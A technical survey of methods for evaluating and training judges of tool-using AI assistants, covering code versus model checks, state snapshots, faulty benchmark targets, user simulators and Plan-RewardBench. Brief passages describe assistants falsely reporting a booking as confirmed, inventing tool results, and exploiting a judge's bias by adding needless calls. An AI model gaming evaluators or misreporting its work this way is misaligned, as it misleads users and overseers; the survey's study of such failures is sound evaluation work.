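Once an evaluator has access to the database, a developer must still decide whether code or a language model should give the verdict. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the options by training assistants with each. Its system, Agent World Model, generates small software environments such as shops and banking apps, each with a real database, a set of tools and ten tasks.

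They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with three kinds of check. In the model-only version, a language model read the trajectory and decided whether the assistant had completed the task. In the code-only version, a program compared the database before and after the run and examined the final answer. In the combined version, the program passed its findings to the language model, which also read the trajectory and made the final decision. The table gives percentage scores on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests tool calls, τ²-bench tests customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

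| Size | Check used in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, best of four | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Model only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Model only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
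| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Model only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combined check was best in every column at every size, apart from one tie. Wang and colleagues also write that checking with code alone works better than checking with the model alone, but this holds in only four of their twelve comparisons: BFCLv3 at 4B and 8B, and the two τ²-bench columns at 8B. The model-only check did better on MCP-Universe at every size and on everything at 14B. Some of these gaps are tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, so the gap there is one task at 4B and nine at 8B.

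Relying on one check alone looks riskier in the results on conversation. The 14B model's single-attempt score on τ²-bench fell from 36.69% to 31.03% after training with the model-only check and to 29.50% with the code-only check, but rose to 39.03% with the combined check. None of the training environments included a conversation with a user, so the experiment tests whether skill with tools carries over to conversation, not how well each check judges a conversation.

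Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of code-based checks to flaws in their generated environments. A language model reviewed a sample of 100 environments and found bugs in 74. A rigid program can count the effects of a bug as a failure by the assistant, whereas a language model that reads the trajectory can detect an error message and allow for it. To test the judge's consistency, they had GPT-5.1 grade 100 trajectories five times each. Its verdict changed at least once for about 9% of them, but the test doesn't measure how often the verdicts were right.

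Vaghasiya and colleagues combine the two in the opposite way in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Code checks the facts first, and a language model then judges only what code cannot check, such as whether the assistant's confirmation was clear. The language model cannot overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were all runs that Tool-Veritas failed but the experts passed.

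No one has compared these two arrangements on the same tasks, so the choice depends on whether the code or the model is less reliable. In a generated environment full of bugs, it makes sense to let the model overrule the code. With a well-tested bookings database, a failed check on the ticket date should be final, since a language model might otherwise accept the assistant's claim that the trip is confirmed.

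### Keeping the state recoverable

A developer can make all of this easier by saving the environment state before the conversation and logging every later change with its time. The state after any change then follows from the one before:

s_t = P( s_(t−1), c_t )

Here c_t is the t-th change and P is the program that applies it. The log must include changes the assistant didn't make. If the airline raises the fare for flight B from $395 to $430, replaying only the assistant's calls will not reproduce the increase.

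Replay works only if the same change always has the same effect. Where it doesn't, the developer needs a full snapshot before each important step, such as a booking. Cui and colleagues found that on desktop computers, restoring a virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage, while repeating the agent's actions often produces a different state. A bookings database is much smaller, so snapshots of it should take less time and storage.

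Snapshots also make it possible to try alternatives. Yuan and colleagues restore a saved state several times, let the assistant make a different decision each time, and compare the outcomes. Restored copies like these would also let look-ahead scoring simulate bookings safely.

The evaluator's tools should be read-only. An evaluator that can make changes might create an unwanted booking, or destroy the evidence by altering the reservation it is investigating. Cui and colleagues found that checking rarely requires changing anything. Because they limited VAGEN to reading, they could run it several times on one copy of the environment without resetting it, and a majority vote over those runs was more accurate than a single verdict. They enforced the limit with instructions and a second model that reviewed VAGEN's actions, but for real use they recommend a sandbox with restricted permissions.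 For a database, an account without write permission is safer than an instruction not to write.

When the assistant's account conflicts with the environment's log, the evaluator should rely on the log. In the flight conversation, the assistant's account is "your trip on 13 May is confirmed", and the log is the booking request that names flight A. Cui and colleagues tested some evaluators that read only screenshots and others that also read what the agent had written. Adding the written record lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% for the weaker agent and raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% for the stronger one, differences of about five and four runs out of 361. The step that removes the agent's plans had a slightly larger effect. Without it, VAGEN's accuracy on the weaker agent's runs, measured against the test scripts, fell from 85.0% to 82.8%. The paper attributes this drop to false statements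 in a weak agent's reasoning.

Finally, the evaluator should judge the assistant only on information it could have found. An evaluator with full access to the airline's records may find a flight on 13 May for $350 that the search tool failed to return. Marking the assistant down for offering flight B at $395 would punish it for a fault in the tool. But if another available search would have returned the cheaper flight, the criticism is fair, because otherwise an assistant could excuse any mistake by not looking.

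Whether the user got the right ticket and whether the assistant acted sensibly are therefore separate questions that need separate labels. Wang and colleagues use a distinct verdict for errors caused by the environment, but their reward formula scores it 0, the same as a mistake by the assistant. Leaving those runs out of training would avoid teaching the assistant that a sound decision was wrong. In some τ²-bench tasks the user also has tools, for example to troubleshoot a phone, and the assistant learns the results only if the user reports them. An evaluator that reads the results from both the user's and the assistant's tools must keep track of which ones the assistant never received.

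### When the target is wrong

Every method that compares a final state with an expected one depends on the expectation being right. In one τ²-bench run that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. Two remained, at $402 and $306, and the assistant correctly answered $708. The benchmark failed it for not including the number 1628, a total that counted flights the user had just asked to cancel. The database and all five expected tool calls were correct. (The paper describes all 112 runs as retail tasks, although this one is plainly about an airline.)

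Such errors are not rare. Keren and colleagues cite earlier work that found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a later version fixed. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, some of the revised tasks are still impossible for any assistant to solve, and some have more than one correct outcome. Test scripts for desktop tasks have similar faults. In Cui and colleagues' study, two human reviewers agreed that the scripts had wrongly failed 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs. In one of those 34, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a short list of names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg".

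The assistant's rules can also conflict with a benchmark's expected behaviour. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in another paper called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had language models compare each task's expected behaviour with the company policy and the user's request. They found generated airline tasks whose expected behaviour broke the policy. In one task, the assistant was expected to offer travel insurance after the booking, which the policy forbids, and to change a passenger's details without explicit confirmation. In another, the user only wanted to cancel, but the expected behaviour began with changing the reservation. An assistant that followed the policy in these cases would lose marks.

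They also scored the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, the latest revision, which people wrote by hand. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the tasks' agreement with the policy 5.3 on average, and GPT-5.4 rated it 3.8. These low scores are weaker evidence than they look because, as Koren and colleagues point out, τ³-bench usually states only the final outcome, and their method deducts marks for omitting the steps before it, even when the outcome is right. The language models' scores also matched a human annotator's only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.67 on 50 tasks, where 1 is perfect.

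Keren and colleagues test new tasks before using them. They first run the reference calls to check that they work. An assistant then attempts the task in conversation with a simulated user. It gets the reference calls as hints, shuffled and with some arguments missing. If it reaches the target, the task is solvable. These tests wouldn't have caught the error in the $1,628 task, because the database target was reachable and the mistake was in the expected message.

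An error in the target can do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose an annotator sets the target for the flight conversation from the traveller's first message and overlooks the later message that moved the trip to 13 May. The target is then a reservation for flight A, so the flawed version earns the reward and the assistant learns to ignore the traveller's correction. Running the reference calls would not reveal the error, because booking flight A succeeds. Someone has to check the target against the whole conversation.

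## Building conversations and training the evaluator

An evaluator needs pairs of better and worse conversations to learn to score them, but such pairs are scarce. People take a long time to compare two long dialogues, so most public preference data consists of single answers or of dialogues that differ only in the last turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that this is true of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a dataset used to train several leading reward models.

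Pairs like these can't teach an evaluator to notice early mistakes, because an error in the second turn appears on both sides of the pair. In the flight conversation, such a pair might compare two replies to the question about euros after the assistant has already booked flight A by mistake. The label depends only on which reply is clearer or converts the fare correctly, so checking the booking doesn't help the evaluator predict it.

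### Making one conversation worse at every turn

MUSIC, short for "multi-step instruction contrast", generates pairs that differ over several turns. One language model plays the user and another plays the assistant.

1. Take a conversation of H turns from an existing collection, pick a number h between 1 and H at random, and keep the first h turns. Two copies of this opening become the start of a better and a worse conversation.
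2. The user simulator reads each copy and writes the next user message for it.
3. In the better conversation, the assistant model answers that message.
4. In the worse one, the assistant model first rewrites the message as a related request with a different meaning, then writes a good answer to the rewritten request.
5. The program discards the rewritten request and stores the user's real message with the mismatched answer.
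6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to five turns.

A user's request for fares on 13 May might be rewritten as one about hotels on that date. The stored reply is fluent and on a related subject, but it doesn't answer the rewritten request. No annotator has to compare the conversations, because the procedure makes one of them worse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for both roles. After discarding conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, they had about 31,000 generated pairs and 73,000 original ones. They trained two scalar reward models from Gemma 2 9B, one on the original pairs alone and the other on both sets.

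The main test used best-of-N sampling, which lets a reward model steer an assistant without training the assistant. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, and the reward model chose one to continue the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, then compared the finished conversations, which were presented in both orders. Across 1,000 opening prompts from two sources, Gemini preferred the conversations steered by the MUSIC model, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. On RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly single-turn pairs, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions (78.6% to 82.5%), while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed (91.9% to 91.6%).

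Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so the MUSIC model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues list this reliance on language models as a limitation. The RewardBench result doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments, but it is weak evidence about performance in conversation. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, which is about 2.2 passes over the original data for the baseline and 1.5 over the larger set for MUSIC. Some of the difference could therefore come from overfitting in the baseline.

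For an assistant that acts on the world, the larger problem is the kind of mistake MUSIC generates. MUSIC has no tools, and its bad replies fail to answer the user, whereas every reply in the flawed flight conversation answers the traveller's question. The user simulator also reads the bad replies before it writes the next message, so it may repeat a question or complain. An evaluator could learn to look for dissatisfied users and miss the wrong ticket, because the traveller doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

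### Cutting tool-use records into single decisions

Li, Tu and colleagues built the training data for ToolRM, their family of judges, from conversations in which the assistant calls tools. They collected about 85,000 tasks from seven public datasets and cut each trajectory after every assistant message or tool call, which gave about 119,000 segments. Each segment consists of a response and its context, which is everything before the response. The turn in which the traveller changes the date would give three segments, ending in the search, the booking and the reply.

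The recorded response serves as the reference. Li, Tu and colleagues dropped segments whose tool calls had failed or did not fit the tool's definition, then had five language models write alternative responses to each remaining context. A program scored each alternative:

s = (1 / N) · Σᵢ mᵢ

N is the number of tool calls in the reference, and mᵢ is the highest match score between the i-th of these calls and any of the alternative's calls to the same tool. The match score is the number of arguments with identical values divided by the number of distinct argument names in the two calls. If the alternative makes the wrong number of calls or repeats one, s is 0.

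Suppose the reference books flight B on 13 May for a passenger named Lee. A response that books flight A on 12 May for Lee matches one of the three arguments and scores 0.33. Another that has the right flight and passenger but no date scores 0.67. The two responses share a context and have different scores, so they can form a training pair.

The team discarded contexts where every alternative scored 1, because there was nothing to compare, and contexts where none did, because the reference was probably faulty. From the remaining pairs they chose 30,000, balancing the sources and the size of the score gap and giving priority to complicated calls. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight judgements for each pair and received a reward of 1 for each judgement that picked the higher-scoring response. An earlier version that scored responses one at a time had learned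 to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls.

The team built TRBench to test the judges, using 2,983 pairs drawn from a public tool-calling benchmark. Training on the 30,000 pairs raised accuracy for every base model. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the base model that improved most and of some competing models.

| Evaluator | Kind | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
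|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | Judge | 57.59 | 33.54 |
| ToolRM, trained from that model | Judge | 71.87 | 52.12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Judge | 64.23 | 41.01 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.23 | 59.80 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 71.17 | 61.21 |

A judge reads each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must choose correctly both times. Independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a scalar model, whose scores don't depend on order. ToolRM's 52% on multi-turn pairs is well above the 25% guessing rate, but it still fails on almost half of them. The two scalar models score higher on these pairs, but under the easier rule. Even the "multi-turn" pairs compare only the tool calls of a single turn, so testing an evaluator on whole conversations requires a benchmark of complete trajectories, such as the one in *Aligning Agents via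 Planning*.

The choice of training pairs mattered a good deal. When Li, Tu and colleagues picked 30,000 pairs at random, accuracy on all pairs fell from 71.87% to 67.24%. A set of 40,000 pairs did worse than 30,000, which they attribute to the simpler calls among the additional pairs.

ToolRM's scoring rule does not cover what the assistant tells the user. If neither the reference nor the alternative contains a tool call, the alternative scores 1. "Your trip on 13 May is confirmed" and "The booking failed" would both score 1, so they could never form a training pair. An evaluator can therefore learn from ToolRM's data that booking flight A was wrong, but not that the assistant's message about the booking was false. The rule also penalises a valid call that differs from the recorded one.

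### Why a changed reply needs a new user

To compare whole conversations, a developer has to continue from each alternative response, and the recorded user messages may no longer fit. If the new assistant reports that there are no seats on 13 May and offers the 14th, the traveller might accept the new date, raise the budget or give up. Cutting the trajectory at the assistant's response avoids this problem because no later user messages are needed.

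Hiring people to write that new message for every branch of every conversation would cost too much, so developers use user simulators. MUSIC already needs one for its five turns, and its simulator writes separate messages for the better and the worse conversation for this reason. As in look-ahead scoring, each branch also needs its own copy of the airline's records.

### How simulated users differ from people

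Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 participants to play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Three separate groups did every task, so the team could also measure how much people differ from each other. GPT-5.2, the assistant that served the participants, then served 31 simulated users.

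*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated user. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four tasks. Both teams found clear differences in how people and GPT-4o behave as customers.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o as the user | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
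| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failed conversations where the user was the main cause | 62.2% | 40.0% | Seshadri and colleagues |

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

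similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. For polite ones, it scores about 48. The index averages four groups of such features with two other scores. One measures how closely the assistant's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Four models that other teams built specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

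Most general-purpose simulators also made the assistant's job easier. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulators giving all the details at once and staying cooperative when the assistant makes a mistake.

The choice of user simulator alone can change a result. Seshadri and colleagues kept the assistant fixed and varied the model that simulated the user. Success rates on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

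They also sorted their 18 tasks by how often the assistant had succeeded in five simulated runs, from none to all five, with three tasks at each level. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, close to the 45.2% with American participants, but the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points at each level. On the tasks the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time.

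The design accounts for some of that error. An assistant that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The assistant would therefore have succeeded at some of the tasks at the lowest level in a sixth run with the same simulator. This effect doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, for whom the average error of the simulated rates was 11.7 points, and in 39.4% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom it was 20.3 points.

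### Few errors and little realism

Simulators seem to do much better in a third study. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a simulated bank, where the assistant has to search about 700 documents for the rules it must follow. Two annotators checked a sample of two conversations for each of 97 tasks, looking for mistakes by the simulated customer. Only 4 of the 194 conversations contained a task-critical error, meaning one that could make even a perfect assistant fail. Examples of such errors include invented identity details and contradictory demands.

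That 2% is much lower than the 40% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues traced to their simulated user. The 2% covers all conversations and the 40% only failed ones, but this accounts for little of the gap because assistants failed most of the banking tasks. Differences in the simulators and definitions account for more. Shi, Zytek and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4o, and gave it explicit rules, such as requesting express delivery if the assistant asks about shipping. They also counted only errors that could make a task impossible, whereas Seshadri and colleagues asked who had caused a particular failure.

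Simulated users can have a low error rate and still be unrealistic. Annotators who look for errors check whether the simulated user followed its instructions. Realism depends on whether it writes and reacts as people do, and people often misread instructions, forget details and lose patience. A simulated traveller who gives the route, date, budget and passenger name in one polite message makes no errors but is unlike most customers. Shi, Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack much of the variety of real ones, including differences in expertise, colloquial language and faulty grammar.

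Realistic messages don't guarantee realistic results either. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several ways of giving a simulator a personality, using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the user without a personality, a judge could easily tell its conversations from human ones, yet the assistant's success rate differed by only 9 points from its rate with people. The PPol method made the conversations much harder to tell apart but widened the gap to 22 points. The paper's own method, CUE, turns a recorded customer's style into written instructions for the simulator. It also made the conversations harder to tell apart, and the gap stayed at 9 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the user, CUE narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12, but with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap widened from 21 to 35.

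A developer who needs training conversations should therefore check a simulator's messages separately from its effect on results. Scripted rules can produce events that ordinary simulators rarely do. A rule such as "if the assistant quotes a fare for 12 May, move the trip to 13 May" guarantees that the conversations include revised requests. Small changes to the prompt are less dependable. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend running large-scale simulations and having people repeat a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks.

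The training labels need similar care. After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated whether the assistant had succeeded. Among conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, they rated 70.6% successful, and among those that passed, they rated 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Faulty tasks probably explain some of this disagreement. But participants also couldn't see the database, so some may have wrongly believed the assistant had succeeded, like the traveller who believes the trip is confirmed. A user's rating is a reasonable label for clarity or patience, but the label for whether the traveller has a ticket should come from the airline's records. A language model's ratings are a poor substitute for the user's opinion, since GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

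A developer could apply MUSIC's idea to actions instead of answers. A simulated traveller and an assistant hold the flight conversation on a copy of the airline's database. At the booking step, the program restores the saved state, changes the request from flight B to flight A, and lets both the original and the changed version continue. A check of the two databases provides the label. Training on these pairs would reward the evaluator for checking the booking.

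### A training loss for whole conversations

Themis learned from one loss that combined a preference between two answers with examples of good tool use. The following formula extends it to conversations. It is a construction, with no experimental results behind it:

L = −log σ( R(C⁺, E⁺) − R(C⁻, E⁻) ) + (α / N) · Σ_C Σₜ [ Σₖ ( L_tool(t, k) + β · L_obs(t, k) ) + ω · L_rationale(t) ]

C⁺ is the better conversation and C⁻ the worse one. E⁺ and E⁻ are the evaluator's records of the checks it made on each, and R is its score for the whole conversation. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to conversations that start from the same scenario but may differ after the first message.

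The second part covers the evaluator's tool use. Σ_C sums over the two conversations, Σₜ over the turns in each, and Σₖ over the evaluator's tool calls at turn t. The three losses in brackets come from Themis, but L_rationale now covers the evaluator's comment on a single turn. N is the total number of turns in the two conversations, and α, β and ω have the same roles as in the original loss.

In the flight example, the first turn needs no check because the trajectory already contains the fare search and its result. The inner sum for that turn is empty, which teaches the evaluator not to call a tool there. At the second turn, the recorded check looks up the reservation and returns flight B for C⁺ and flight A for C⁻. The rationale then compares each result with the date the traveller asked for. At the third turn, a calculator multiplies each ticket's fare by 0.90 and gets €355.50 for C⁺ and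 €342 for C⁻.

Dividing by N keeps the examples of tool use from outweighing the preference in the loss. Suppose the expression in square brackets averages 0.8 per turn and the preference term is 0.31. For two conversations of ten turns each, the undivided sum would be 16, and the preference would make up only 2% of the loss. After division, the sum is 0.8 and the preference makes up 28%. Division was less necessary in the original loss because Li, Chai and colleagues discarded examples with more than three interaction steps.

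Producing the data would take a lot of work. A set with as many pairs as ToolRM's would have 30,000 pairs of conversations. At ten turns per conversation, that is 600,000 turns, about 20 times the number of answers in TARA's training set. Each turn needs either a recorded check or a decision that none is necessary. Every check must also run on the environment state saved at that turn, to avoid the late-check error.

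Reinforcement learning could avoid most of this work. The developer would drop the second part of the loss, let the evaluator choose its own checks, and reward it for preferring the right conversation. Xu and colleagues found that a judge that runs code can learn without recorded examples. At 4 billion parameters, their version without a teacher scored 1.2% higher than the one that started from a stronger model's examples. This is harder with long conversations, because a single reward for the final preference doesn't identify which of thirty checks was useful. The developer could compromise by training on a small set of recorded checks first, then using reinforcement learning.

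### Should the evaluator learn to predict tool results?

The weight β determines whether the evaluator is trained to predict the text its tools return. With β at 1, it learns to predict an observation such as "Flight B, 13 May" as well as to write the call that produces it. With β at 0, it still reads the observation and can use it, but the loss ignores those tokens, which is called masking. β does not apply to observations from the assistant's own tools, which are only input because they belong to the conversation under review.

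Li, Chai and colleagues found that predicting observations helped Themis. When they set β to 0, its overall accuracy fell from 93.31% to 90.90%. The entire net loss came from questions that need a calendar and then a weather service, where accuracy dropped from 99.31% to 73.51%, or about 37 pairs. The other categories together gained about two pairs. In the calendar and weather questions, the second call needs the date that the first one returns. Training to predict dates may have helped Themis use them correctly, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

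Xu and colleagues mask the interpreter's output when they train TIR-Judge, both in reinforcement learning and in imitation of recorded examples. They argue that the judge could otherwise memorise particular outputs and that masking makes training more stable. *AutoTIR* (2025), which trains a model to choose between code, search and plain reasoning, also masks tool results to keep them from biasing the updates.

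*SimpleTIR* (2025), a method for training models to reason with tools over several steps, gives a reason specific to reinforcement learning. The model should get credit only for text that it wrote. The training objective therefore uses a mask mᵢ, which is 1 for each token from the model and 0 for each token from a tool:

average = Σᵢ mᵢ · ℓᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the training term for token i. If an evaluator writes 60 tokens and the airline's system returns a 240-token reservation record, an average without the mask would give 80% of its weight to text the evaluator didn't write. After a correct verdict, the unmasked update would also make the evaluator more likely to generate that record itself.

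These findings conflict less than they seem to. Themis learned from recorded examples, and its gain came from calendar and weather services that answered questions about specific dates. Predicting such results can teach a model facts that stay true. A $395 fare will change, however, and an evaluator trained to predict it might rely on the memorized price rather than a new search.

In reinforcement learning, masking every tool result is the sensible default. When training on recorded examples, a developer could set β separately for each tool, such as 1 for the calendar and calculator and 0 for fares and reservations. To compare this with full masking, the developer would need test cases in which the airline's system now returns a different result from the one in the training data.

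## Testing the evaluator before relying on it

An evaluator trained on synthetic pairs can do well on similar pairs and much worse elsewhere, as OpenReward did. An evaluator of conversations should therefore be tested on data from a different source. The worse conversation in each pair should be nearly right, because an evaluator can reject an obviously bad one without checking anything. A judge that compares two conversations should see them in both orders, since many judges favour one position. People should confirm a sample of the labels. Results should also be broken down by conversation length and type of failure, because an average can hide a weakness in the cases a developer cares about most.

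### Near-misses in single tool calls

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces FC-RewardBench, a test of this kind for single tool calls. (This ToolRM is a family of scalar reward models, unrelated to the judges of the same name by Li, Tu and colleagues.) Each of the 1,500 items in FC-RewardBench has a user's request, a list of tools, one correct call and one incorrect call. The incorrect calls are real mistakes by 25 language models. In one item, the incorrect call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6.

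In 650 items an argument has the wrong value, in 403 the call names the wrong function, and in 245 the number of calls is wrong. Only 15 have a faulty output format, so an evaluator would miss most of the errors if it checked format alone. Even so, all six language-model judges that the team tested chose correctly more than 80% of the time.

Items like these could compare a booking request for 12 May with one for 13 May, but only if a single message stated the date. They come from the single-turn part of BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, so they include no earlier messages for the evaluator to use and no reply to the user for it to assess. TRBench adds the earlier dialogue but still compares individual responses.

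### Pairs of whole trajectories

Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (April 2026), has 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories in four families. The last column gives Cohen's kappa for two people who independently chose the better trajectory in each sampled pair.

| Family | Pairs | The better trajectory | Typical faults in the worse one | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses a harmful request promptly | Helps, refuses too late, or refuses something harmless | 0.86 |
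| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that no suitable tool exists | Makes needless calls or invents results | 0.81 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Finds out why a call failed and changes something | Repeats the same call, gives up, or invents a result | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the request under its current terms | Follows an outdated plan or contradicts its tools | 0.71 |

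The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of requests with real tool descriptions and recorded results. Several language models attempted each task many times under different prompts and settings, and these attempts make up 70% of the trajectories. For another 22%, a language model added one fault to a good trajectory. It could change the assistant's visible text but not its tool calls or their results. A program inserted faults into the remaining 8%, for example by dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call.

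Three language-model judges then scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the team used the median. If the judges' scores differed by two points or more, or they disagreed about a critical fault, the trajectory went through a second review, and the team discarded it if it was still ambiguous. The team then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones and balanced the pairs for length. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if a separate judge, comparing the two directly, also preferred the higher-scoring one.

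The human check covered 291 pairs. The two people mostly agreed with each other (kappas of 0.71 to 0.86), but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the language models' labels, which every accuracy figure depends on. Some of those labels are based on very small differences between replies. In one pair, a parent asks about storms near Tampa Bay, and the assistant's only tools search for wallpaper. Both replies say that a weather tool is missing, then offer to look up the weather with other tools, which can't do it. The reply labeled worse differs only in asking which weather website the parent prefers, so a reasonable reader might call the pair a tie.

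### What the average hides

Scalar models scored each trajectory separately. Judges compared each pair in both orders, and the benchmark averaged the two results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 21 evaluators.

| Evaluator | Kind | Average of all seven splits | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 | 63.73 |
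| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 | 66.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 69.07 | 47.53 | 67.31 | 78.43 | 75.55 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 | 69.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Judge | 66.75 | 64.66 | 74.93 | 40.69 | 57.82 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | Judge | 50.67 | 36.23 | 51.59 | 49.51 | 50.45 |

Qwen-Plus has the best average score, and GPT-5 is less than 1.5 points behind. But GPT-5 leads Qwen-Plus by 29 points on safety refusal and trails it by 23 on hard multi-turn planning, where GPT-5 does no better than guessing. Despite its average, GPT-5 would be a poor evaluator for an assistant whose users keep changing their travel dates.

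The ranking of the top evaluators means little, because nine evaluators score within 1.4 points of each other and the average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The error is that large because the average gives seven splits (four of them for planning) equal weight, so 51 safety pairs count as much as 361 recovery pairs. Qwen-Plus may also have had a small advantage, because it wrote some of the trajectories. GPT-5 made the small edits to others.

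Accuracy held up on inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators scored below 50%. Judges' accuracy dropped most steeply, probably because they read two trajectories at once. The results beyond 32,000 tokens suggest a risk but give only a rough estimate of its size, because few pairs can be that long. The longest trajectory has 29,622 tokens, so the input length must count both trajectories together, and even the hard multi-turn planning tasks average only about 6,500 tokens per trajectory.

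Splitting the results by number of turns shows a different pattern. Judges' accuracy rose from 60.2% on pairs with five or fewer turns to 65.8% on pairs with more than 30, while scalar models' accuracy fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. These turns appear to include tool calls and results, because tasks with a single request average 7 to 14 turns. The shortest pairs come largely from the tool-irrelevance family, so the type of task may explain some of these differences.

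The benchmark seems to identify useful evaluators. In a separate experiment with only five evaluators, an assistant made four attempts at each BFCL task and each evaluator picked one. Random picks scored 49.32%, and perfect picks would have scored 61.47%. Qwen-Plus reached 55.14%, about half of the possible gain, while Llama-3.2-8B gained almost nothing at 49.41%.

### Four ways to misjudge a booking

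*Aligning Agents via Planning* reviews wrong verdicts and describes several recurring patterns, but not how often each occurs. All of these patterns could affect the flight conversation.

Weak judges often give credit for carrying out the original plan even after the user has changed the request. Such a judge would prefer the assistant that booked flight A, because its search and booking both succeeded.

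A judge can mistake needless tool calls for diligence. When the traveller asks for the price in euros, one assistant converts the fare it already has, while another searches for fares again first. A judge with this bias prefers the second assistant. If the fare has risen to $430 in the meantime, it rewards a quote of €387 for a ticket that cost less. The paper warns that an assistant could exploit the bias by adding irrelevant calls.

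Judges also accept blind retries as recovery from an error. Suppose the airline rejects a booking because the passenger's date of birth is missing. An assistant that asks for the date and tries again has solved the problem, but a judge may also credit an assistant for persistence when it sends the same incomplete request three times.

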